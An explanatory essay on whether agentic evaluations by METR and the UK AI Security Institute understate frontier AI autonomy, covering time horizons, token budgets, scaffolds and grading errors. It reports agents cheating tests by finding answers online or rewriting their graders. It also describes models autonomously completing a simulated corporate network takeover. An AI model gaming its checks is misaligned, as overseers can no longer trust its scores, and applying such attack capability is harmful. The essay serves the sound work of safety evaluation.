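# Do agentic evaluations understate how autonomous frontier AI is?

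## What does it mean for a test to understate an AI agent's autonomy?

An agentic evaluation is a test in which an AI model works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, and the evaluator scores the outcome. The model works without help and within a limit on effort. Older tests of language models mostly consisted of single questions with marked answers. Companies and governments use the results of agentic evaluations to judge a model's autonomy, meaning its ability to successfully complete long, multi-step tasks without human help. That judgement informs decisions about whether to release the model and what safeguards to put around it.

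Two of the best-known evaluators are METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government. Researchers at both have argued that their own scores tend to understate AI agents' autonomy. A score records what a model achieved during a test, so understanding how it could be too low requires knowing how evaluators produce it.

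### One evaluation from start to finish

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe a typical task from METR's collection in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The model receives some data files and must write a Python script that converts them from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. The task consists of written instructions, the starting files and a small program that checks the result. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks under the same conditions, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. It rates this one at 56 minutes. Near the short end of the collection is a multiple-choice question that takes three seconds. One of the longer tasks, at eight hours, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty.

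A language model only produces text, so the evaluator wraps it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, some memory and a loop of actions. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a sandboxed computer and returns the output or error message, and the model chooses its next action. METR's basic scaffold in the 2025 paper offered little more than Python, a command line and a way to trim the record of the run when it grew too long for the model to read. Many people also call the scaffold a harness, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, use that word only for the infrastructure that hosts and grades the run.

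The loop ends when the model submits its work or the run hits a limit, often a token budget. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the budget caps how many it may use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count what the model reads, what it writes and its private reasoning towards the cap. A scaffold usually feeds the record of the run back to the model at every step, so a long task uses many tokens even when the model writes little.

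Before the runs that count, evaluators carry out elicitation, which means getting the model to show its best performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. Staff try the new model on a small development set, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix any failures caused by the setup. They then launch six runs on each task of a larger test set, around a thousand runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, so the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. After the runs finish, staff look for cheating (a passing score that the model got by exploiting the test), check whether the token budget was large enough and re-score runs where necessary.

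METR reduces each run to a one for success or a zero for failure, so a run that gets most of the way counts as a failure. Some tasks produce a graded result, such as how far the model reduced an error measure. For these, METR sets the threshold for success at human performance.

### The time horizon

A bare pass rate depends on how many easy tasks the test happens to contain. METR therefore converts it into a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which it predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate. Kwa and colleagues fit this curve to each model's results:

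$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and *β* are numbers fitted for each model. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratios between task times matter, so going from 10 minutes to 20 lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from 5 hours to 10.

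Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These values put *β* very close to 1 (in natural logarithms), so the formula simplifies to odds of success equal to *h* divided by *t*. On a 15-minute task the odds are 59 to 15, or roughly four to one, which is an 80% chance of success. On a 59-minute task the odds are even. The model has about a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task and about an 11% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

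A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is largely a blend of tasks the model can do and tasks it apparently can't, so it doesn't mean the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The dispute about understatement is over whether the model really can't do the tasks it consistently fails.

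AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to AISI's testing setup, which allows 2.5 million tokens per task, and to tasks that resemble those in its suite. AISI adds that the token cap leads it to understate what frontier models can do. Headlines tend to report the 16 minutes without these conditions.

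The time-horizon scale also has errors, and they don't all bias the results in the same direction. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, which inflates the horizons, because the people it hires know less about the job than someone who does it daily. But it also ignores failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst who reworked METR's data, found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28–47%. The same post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), estimates that a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Its fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier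 for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. These errors are a good reason not to take any single horizon too literally. Evaluators who say that tests understate autonomy usually mean a different problem, which starts with agents' failed runs.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task under those conditions. A failure is much harder to interpret. Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to what went wrong. In seven, the model made an error of reasoning or arithmetic, and in six it planned badly or chose the wrong tools. In sixteen, it abandoned the task early, submitting nonsense or an unchecked answer. Its score of zero on those sixteen tasks doesn't show whether it was unable to do them or whether a scaffold that made it check its work would have turned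 some of them into passes.

How much a failed test reveals about a model depends on the test's setup. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't do some task, and that a capable model would pass this particular test 90% of the time. After one failure, the evaluator's belief that the model is capable should fall from 50% to about 9%. If the tools are poor and the budget tight, so that even a capable model would pass only 30% of the time, the same failure should lower that belief only to about 41%. Repeating the run six times averages out bad luck, but all six attempts share the same token cap and scaffold, and a flaw in either can make them all fail.

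This is why evaluators describe scores as lower bounds. Kwa and colleagues call their results "a reasonable lower bound" because elicitation was limited. Even the models that got the most attention had two or three engineer-weeks of it, and the others ran on the same scaffold with minor changes at most. AISI noted in 2025 that a pass rate alone doesn't show how many more tasks further engineering would solve. A more practical check, from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, is to plot the score against the token budget. If this capability curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound. A flat curve is better evidence of a real limit, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that a timeout or a cap on turns can also flatten it.

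The lower bound depends on two conditions that people who argue that tests understate autonomy sometimes overlook. First, the agent's successes must be real. Every model that AISI has tested for cheating attempted it, and Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found the answers in blog posts or rewrote the code that graded them. Undetected cheating may make a score too high to serve as a lower bound. Second, the bound applies only to tasks like those in the test, which tend to be tidy and self-contained. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of the tasks would predict.

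### The inability argument

Safety decisions often need an upper bound on what a model can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. Below a certain level, the company may go ahead without the more expensive protections. To show that a model is below that level, the company makes an inability argument, a claim that the model is safe because tests show it cannot do the dangerous thing.

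The argument has roughly three premises: a model that could do the dangerous thing could also do certain test tasks, this model failed those tasks, and the evaluators tried about as hard to get a success as anyone will later. The conclusion is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. This depends heavily on the premise about effort, which is the hardest to check because thousands of people will build scaffolds, spend money and share tricks after release.

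In September, METR (2026) published its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which examined, among other questions, whether the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic. METR had five tasks for capability testing and access to the model over ten business days, and it called the evaluation preliminary. Anyone who confidently answered "no" from such tests would have to be sure that Anthropic's engineers, with months to adapt the model to their work, would not get much more out of it than METR did.

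In 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, named the wider problem the "evals gap", meaning the gap between the tests that safety policies rely on and the tests that exist. Part of the gap is missing coverage. Another part is elicitation, since evaluators have no principled way to measure how hard they tried to draw out a model's abilities, so they can't put an upper limit on what it can do. Apollo compared this to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer forbidden questions. Developers search for jailbreaks before release, but users find new ones within hours or days.

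Apollo's staff hoped for forecasts and did not expect strict guarantees. The idea was to estimate the range of capabilities that better elicitation might draw out of a model over the next few years, and to act if the top of that range (say, its 95% upper bound) crossed a danger threshold. Sceptics replied that such a forecast would still rest largely on expert intuition, because testing a model from the outside provides only limited evidence. They are right that the forecast would not be proof, but developers have to make release decisions without proof, and later results can at least show a stated range to be wrong.

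### Three claims that people run together

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Someone who calls that figure too low could mean three different things.

Someone who says a test understates Opus 4.6's autonomy could mean that the model itself can do more than the test showed. The cause would be either under-elicitation or spurious failures, which are runs that failed because of the test setup. The evidence comes from rerunning the same model with one thing changed, such as a larger budget, a different scaffold or a repaired task, or from reading the logs of failed runs. Kirgis and colleagues read such logs from a test in which agents handle airline customers, and concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the measured reliability of frontier agents by nearly 50%. The remedy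 is a better setup, and even small repairs can matter a good deal. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true success rate on 59-minute tasks had been 60% instead of 50%, its time horizon at the same slope would have been almost an hour and a half.

Or they could mean that the test would give much the same reading for a stronger model. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to show where its ability ends, and the margin of error widens. For Opus 4.6, on a suite that METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called nearly saturated, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Fixing this requires harder tasks rather than more tokens. The interval also widens downwards, so such a test may be overstating the model's ability. The problem remained in November, when METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*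 that the capabilities of public models were getting harder to measure.

The remaining possibility is that the 12-hour figure is accurate for Opus 4.6, but a stronger model existed that METR had not tested. METR warns readers against treating its published horizons as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among those it had not yet covered. Companies also keep some models entirely internal. Better elicitation on Opus 4.6 would not reveal a stronger model. Evidence of one comes from release dates, company disclosures and visits by outsiders, and the remedy is to give outside evaluators access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the benefits and limits of this access. METR got a close look inside the company and could publish its main conclusions about risk,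 but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Fixing one of these faults can make another worse. Better elicitation raises a model's scores, bringing it closer to the top of the test, where scores become unreliable.

A forecast that turns out too low is different from a test that understates autonomy. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was already halfway there, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative. Her error was about the speed of progress, and a test exposed it, so it is not evidence that tests understate what models can do.

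### Why the direction of the error matters

Most of the people who argue that tests understate autonomy run evaluations for a living. They know their tests' weak points better than anyone, but they also stand to gain from more funding for testing. Still, they have a sound reason to worry about understatement in particular. A score that is too high may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards or delay a useful product, while one that is too low may lead it to release a model with a dangerous ability without the safeguards its own policy requires. The developer may then discover the ability through an incident. AISI argues that the stakes grow as people give agents harder work and more freedom.

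None of that shows that the scores are far too low. In its loosest form, the claim that a test understates autonomy is impossible to refute, because someone can always say that a better scaffold or a bigger budget would have changed the result. The claim becomes useful once someone measures how much a particular model's score on particular tasks rises after a specific change to the test. The token budget is the easiest change to test, since an evaluator can give the same model the same task and let it run for longer.

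## How much capability do limits on inference compute hide?

Evaluators cap an agent's inference compute, the computation it spends while working on a task, because long runs cost money and a common cap makes old and new models easier to compare. For years the cap made little difference, because agents given more compute tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from a mistake. That changed in cybersecurity with the models released in November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post with the AI security company Irregular, reports that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed.

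### One long run or several short ones

An agent can use extra tokens in series or in parallel. In series, a single run continues for longer, which gives the agent time to explore, notice a mistake and try something else. In parallel, several shorter runs start from scratch, and the evaluator counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds.

Parallel runs help only if a short run has some chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance. But if the task takes about 10 million tokens and each attempt stops at 1 million, *p* is close to zero. Ten attempts will then almost certainly all fail, though together they use as many tokens as one long run that could have finished.

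McFadyen and colleagues gave models the same total token budget either as one long run or as ten short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents work on real software projects, it raised the score only from 67% to 70%, and it helped only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens. Newer models gained less from fresh starts. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

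### The budget sweeps

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. Agents could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs they learned whether each answer was correct, and in the rest they learned only that the scaffold had saved it. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

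The paper also uses existing AISI data from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. These runs had a cap of 50 million tokens.

Evaluators can plot a whole capability curve from long runs by recording when each success came. A run that succeeds after 6 million tokens counts as a failure at every smaller budget. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, notes that its own curves show when the recorded runs succeeded, and that an agent that knew it had a smaller budget might have worked differently. If it would have hurried and succeeded sooner, the curves understate what it can do on a small budget.

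AISI found that the success rate on its cyber tasks rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some of those took up to 50 million. The suite has around 70 tasks, so 8% is about six tasks, and a different selection of tasks could easily change that figure. The latest models scored higher still with budgets above 100 million tokens.

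AISI also reported that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%. Many published tests already allow far more than 1 million tokens, so they may miss less capability than this gain implies. McFadyen and colleagues converted the usual limits on time or turns into tokens and measured how much the score rose beyond the most generous limit.

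| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Raised budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

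The usual limits on SWE-Bench Pro run from about half a million tokens to 16 million. A test with the lowest limit could miss most of the gain that AISI measured, but 16 million tokens would be enough to capture almost all of it. Readers often can't tell what limit a test used, because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked didn't give one. The mathematics gain is also uncertain, because it comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

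The scoring in these sweeps was generous, because a run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the agent later changed its answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points if the agent was told whether it was right and 9 if it wasn't. Someone who asks a model an open research question can't provide that feedback. The cyber results are closer to real use, because a hacker can usually tell the model whether a break-in worked.

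### Why the curves rise so smoothly

Success rates on agentic tests tend to rise by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain this in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* by looking at one task at a time. On a given task, the number of tokens a model needs varies little, on a logarithmic scale, from one successful run to the next. The model's chance of success therefore stays low until the budget nears that number and then rises quickly.

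If 100 tasks require between 10,000 and 100 million tokens, with 25 tasks in each tenfold band, then every tenfold increase in the budget across that range adds 25 points to the score. The average rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget, even though each task goes from failure to success over a narrow range of budgets. That narrow range also explains why many short attempts are a poor substitute for one long one, since few runs finish in a tenth of the usual tokens.

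A run that hits the cap therefore has an unknown result. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), which studies language models answering questions under a token limit, calls such cases "right-censored", a term medical statisticians use for patients who are still alive when a study ends. The paper estimates separate probabilities for a correct answer, a wrong answer and no answer within the limit. An ordinary pass rate scores wrong and missing answers alike as zero.

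### Why the longest tasks run out first

AISI compared the human time for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. In both sets the relationship was roughly a power law:

$$N = c\,t^{a}$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens, *t* is the human time and *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* was between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. An agent with a fixed token budget therefore has plenty for the short tasks but runs out on the longest.

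AISI's clearest example is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The agent starts with access to the network and has to move between machines, steal passwords and take over the whole system. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first success, in April 2026, when this Anthropic model completed 3 of its 10 runs under a cap of 100 million tokens. No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no successes.

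Models needed a large token budget on The Last Ones, but it was far from enough. With 100 million tokens each, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so attacking it was easier than attacking a real, well-protected company.

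The power law describes an average, and individual tasks can lie far from it. Mythos Preview solved the six longest capture-the-flag tasks, which each take a person eight hours or more, on every attempt and within 2.5 million tokens. The Last Ones takes a person about twice as long but took at least twelve times that token budget. Digital Today, a Korean news outlet, reported that GPT-5.5 took about ten minutes to solve a reverse-engineering task that might take an expert 12 hours.

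*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found similar scatter on 500 software repairs. The rank correlation between experts' ratings of difficulty and the tokens that agents used was only 0.32. About 11% of the tasks that experts expected to take over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task they expected to take under 15 minutes. The ratings fall into a few broad groups, so they are a cruder measure than AISI's times, but the results cast doubt on setting a budget for one task from its human time alone.

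The exponent is also uncertain. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) estimates it at 0.64 for GPT-5.4 on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. Like AISI's estimate, this one uses only problems that models solved, which probably makes it too low because the long tasks that would have taken the most tokens are the most likely to be missing from the data. AISI's round figures suggest steeper growth. They put a one-minute task at thousands of tokens and a one-hour task at millions, which is about a thousand times as many tokens for 60 times the human time. With an exponent of 1.0, the one-hour task would take only 60 times as many tokens.

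### Twenty times the budget, seven times the horizon

The power law provides a rough test of whether tokens are all that holds agents back. If they were, a budget of *B* tokens would be enough for tasks up to a length of

$$t = \left(\frac{B}{c}\right)^{1/a}$$

Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens multiplies *B* by 20. The longest task within reach should then become 20 times longer if *a* is 1, and about 72 times longer if *a* is 0.7.

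The measured gain was much smaller. AISI estimated that the frontier time horizon on its cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, a factor of seven. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a factor of six. The small token budget therefore hid a lot of capability, but it was probably not the only obstacle, since agents still fail some of the longer tasks when given more tokens.

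A person who is paid by the hour costs twice as much for a task that is twice as long. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, expects the cost of AI agents to rise in a similar way on short tasks. Beyond some length that depends on the model's ability, each further gain takes more and more compute. On this view, much of the rise from 2 hours to 14 reflects the extra compute that longer tasks ordinarily need, and the shortfall from a 20-fold gain would come from tasks beyond that length.

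In July, METR (2026) suggested that evaluators should report the rate of return as well as the score where returns to spending haven't levelled off. One measure is elasticity, the percentage gain in output for each 1% of extra spending. With tokens as a proxy for spending, AISI's figures imply an elasticity of log 7 / log 20, or about 0.65. At that rate, doubling the token budget would extend the horizon by a little under 60%.

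The two horizons used in this arithmetic are less certain than they look, because both are read from a fitted curve at 80% success. That standard is stricter than the one behind the power law, which uses the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task. A budget large enough for one lucky run may be too small for the model to succeed in four runs out of five. If the gap between those two budgets grows with task length, the 80% horizon will rise more slowly than the power law predicts, even for a model that could do every task with enough tokens.

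The 14-hour figure also matches or exceeds the length of the longest tasks in AISI's suite. In May, the longest took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. AISI wrote then that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon. Its July estimate came from a penalised fit, which pulls extreme values towards moderate ones, so the true gain could be larger than sevenfold. Even under the small budget, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, so the 2-hour figure can't mean that longer tasks were out of reach.

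### Why newer models lose more to a small budget

The same cap limits some models more than others. McFadyen and colleagues tested whether newer models could solve more tasks, solve them more reliably or solve them with fewer tokens. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and mostly on the harder tasks in cybersecurity, mathematics and command-line work. Reliability improved on five. Token use fell on only four, so the tokens newer models save on easy tasks don't reliably offset those they use on the hard tasks they can now solve.

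On cybersecurity tasks, the newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. The rank correlation between a model's release date and the size of that gain was 0.94. It was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, with only six models, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. The claim that small token budgets hide more capability as models improve is well supported for cyber tasks but less so elsewhere.

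The token budget affects estimates of how fast the frontier is moving. For models released in the year to July 2026, AISI found that the trend in cyber horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Applying that to AISI's well-known doubling time of 4.7 months, which would give about 2.9 months, would mix figures from different periods. AISI calculated the 4.7 months in February from models released since late 2024, all at the smaller budget. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin without any extra tokens, so the doubling time over the past year was probably shorter than 4.7 months even at the smaller budget. If it was four months, for example, a 60% steeper trend would mean two and a half months at the larger budget. Both trends also depend on a small number of models.

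Progress on individual tasks is much less even than the averages suggest. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. An evaluator who tests only the newest model, even with a huge inference budget, can therefore miss something an older model could do.

### Where extra tokens stop helping

On HealthBench, which tests models' responses to medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying an exploit. A model that is unsure of a diagnosis can think for longer, but the test gives it no feedback on whether it is getting closer to the right one.

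With the same total budget, making ten separate attempts raised the HealthBench success rate from 50% to 78%. Some of that gain probably comes from grading errors. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers, and its scores often differed by 0.2 or more from those of stronger judges, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Picking the best of ten attempts favours answers that the grader overrated. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in the two directions cancel out, which is true of a simple average but not of a best-of-ten score.

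The evidence from software tasks is mixed. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used up the whole budget, and all six models' scores were still rising at the cap. On SWE-Bench Pro, under 8% of such runs used it all. The scaffold stopped nearly all the rest because the agent kept submitting the same answer. A bigger budget would help little in those runs, since the agent already treated its work as finished. AISI also noted in March that METR's results suggested the gains at high budgets might not extend to all software tasks.

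Using more tokens can be a sign of a weaker agent. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), where agents design the physical layout of electronic circuits, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 using an average of 11 million tokens per task. GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, used three times as many and scored 0.48. Still, the paper concludes that most of the agents it tested could benefit from larger budgets.

Every model's performance probably plateaus at some inference budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found a plateau for models from every release period it examined, though later models plateaued at larger budgets. In April, AISI saw Mythos Preview still making progress on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used the later, stronger version and found that its performance had almost levelled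 off by the same point.

### Would anyone spend that much?

AISI's runs at 50 million tokens per task cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. People could plausibly spend that much on one task, so scores at that budget are relevant to real risks.

They are this cheap because an agent mostly rereads earlier text from its own run. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) measured agents on 60 tasks and found that 99.1% of their tokens were input. About 95% of that input was cached, meaning that the provider had already processed it, and providers usually charge much less for cached text. In a run of 50 million tokens with those proportions, the model would write about 450,000 tokens, read about 2.7 million new ones, and reread about 47 million from the cache.

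Longer attacks are affordable too. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Ten attempts would cost about $850, probably less than a specialist would charge for 20 hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful attack on a newer and much harder simulated network took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for that test, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

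Prices for a given level of skill are also falling. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, performed about as well on AISI's narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. Based on advertised prices, tasks that both models solved every time cost an estimated $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5. But on The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

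A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use, because failed runs also cost money. Irregular therefore divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. In the robot tests of *OpenRUA*, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of three models but cost $93.30 per success, compared with $18.90 and $11.20 for the other two. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on hard tasks first falls as the budget grows, because more runs finish, and later rises, because runs that won't succeed continue for longer. A sensible user would stop near the budget with the lowest cost per success, which may be well below the budget needed to show everything a model can do.

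There is less evidence about what people spend in practice. In one case, AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own research platform. One model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. Finding it took under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Professionals with a valuable target will spend more than casual users, but they are also the people safety evaluations most need to consider.

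The cost objection is stronger for evaluators, who must pay for many tasks and repeats. The full evaluation that Jorgensen and colleagues analysed had five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens a run. At AISI's average of $10 a run, it would cost a little over $5,000 per model. One model has already used a billion tokens in a run on MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding whole programs. With that many tokens for every run, the same design would cost about $107,000. Success grows with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of the budget raises the score by the same amount.

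Runs with low token limits can still provide some of the information evaluators need. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart from 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens. They were much less successful at predicting which new tasks a new model would be able to complete, and those may be the tasks that matter for a safety decision. AISI is now trying to work out the smallest token budget at which a test is still informative. That budget will depend partly on the scaffold, since an agent can't use 50 million tokens unless something condenses the record of its work along the way. AISI couldn't say precisely how much of the gain in its March experiments came from the models and how much came from the scaffold.

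## How much does the scaffold change what a model can do?

The scaffold determines how much of a long run stays in the model's context. It also sets the model's tools, its opening instructions and what happens if it stops early. Companies that sell coding agents put a lot of engineering into these choices, while evaluators often use simpler scaffolds. If the same model can do much more with a commercial scaffold, the evaluators' scores are too low.

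Two tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, gave seemingly conflicting results on how much the scaffold matters. Changing the scaffold nearly doubled the model's score on a test of reproducing scientific papers, but a similar change made no measurable difference on METR's tasks.

### Four ways to run the same model

METR measures most time horizons with two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. It has compared them with Codex and Claude Code, the commercial coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

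ReAct is the basic agent loop, in which the model takes one action at a time. For example, it might run a program, read the error message and use it to choose the next action.

Triframe uses several copies of the model to choose each action. One copy first advises on strategy. Several others then each propose an action, such as adding logging or opening a suspicious file. More copies then compare the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. METR built Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

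Codex runs a simple loop much like ReAct's, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main loop is also simple, but the model can start subagents at any point to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model far more elaborate instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also optimised these products for their own models, whereas METR hasn't optimised ReAct or Triframe for those models.

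In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that the instructions and tool descriptions that accompany every step take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line.

### From 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data from a published paper. The agent has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), hosted at Princeton University, tested models on it with a scaffold called CORE-Agent, which can run different models while everything else stays the same. Opus 4.5 scored 42%.

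The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and it scored 78%. The HAL team spent three days checking his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Carlini had also found several grading problems, and the score rose to 95% after the team corrected them.

Most of the errors came from how the team had set the accepted answers. It had run each task three times by hand and accepted any number within the range those runs predicted. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected answers based on reasonable readings of them. The team re-marked eight tasks by hand and dropped a ninth because the paper's dataset was no longer online. These faults had attracted little notice when the best agents scored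 about 20%, but they became obvious once Opus 4.5 was solving tasks by valid methods the team hadn't expected.

Of the 53-point rise from 42% to 95%, 36 points came with the new scaffold and 17 with the new grading. That split depends on the order of the changes, because the 42% was scored under the old grading. The model passed 19 of 45 tasks in CORE-Agent and 35 of 45 in Claude Code, which became 42 of 44 after the grading corrections. If the corrections had also turned all eight re-marked tasks into passes for CORE-Agent, its score would have been 27 of 44, or 61%. If they had turned none into passes, it would have been 19 of 44, or 43%. Under correct grading, the scaffold therefore added between 34 and 52 points.

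Claude Code was also cheaper with Opus 4.5, at $87 against more than $150 for CORE-Agent on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. Neither figure includes a discount for cached text. Other Claude models gained much less from switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code, and one did worse.

| Model | Released (2025) | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in tasks solved (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May | 33% | 47% | +6 |
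| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | 51% | 42% | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 42% | 78% | +16 |

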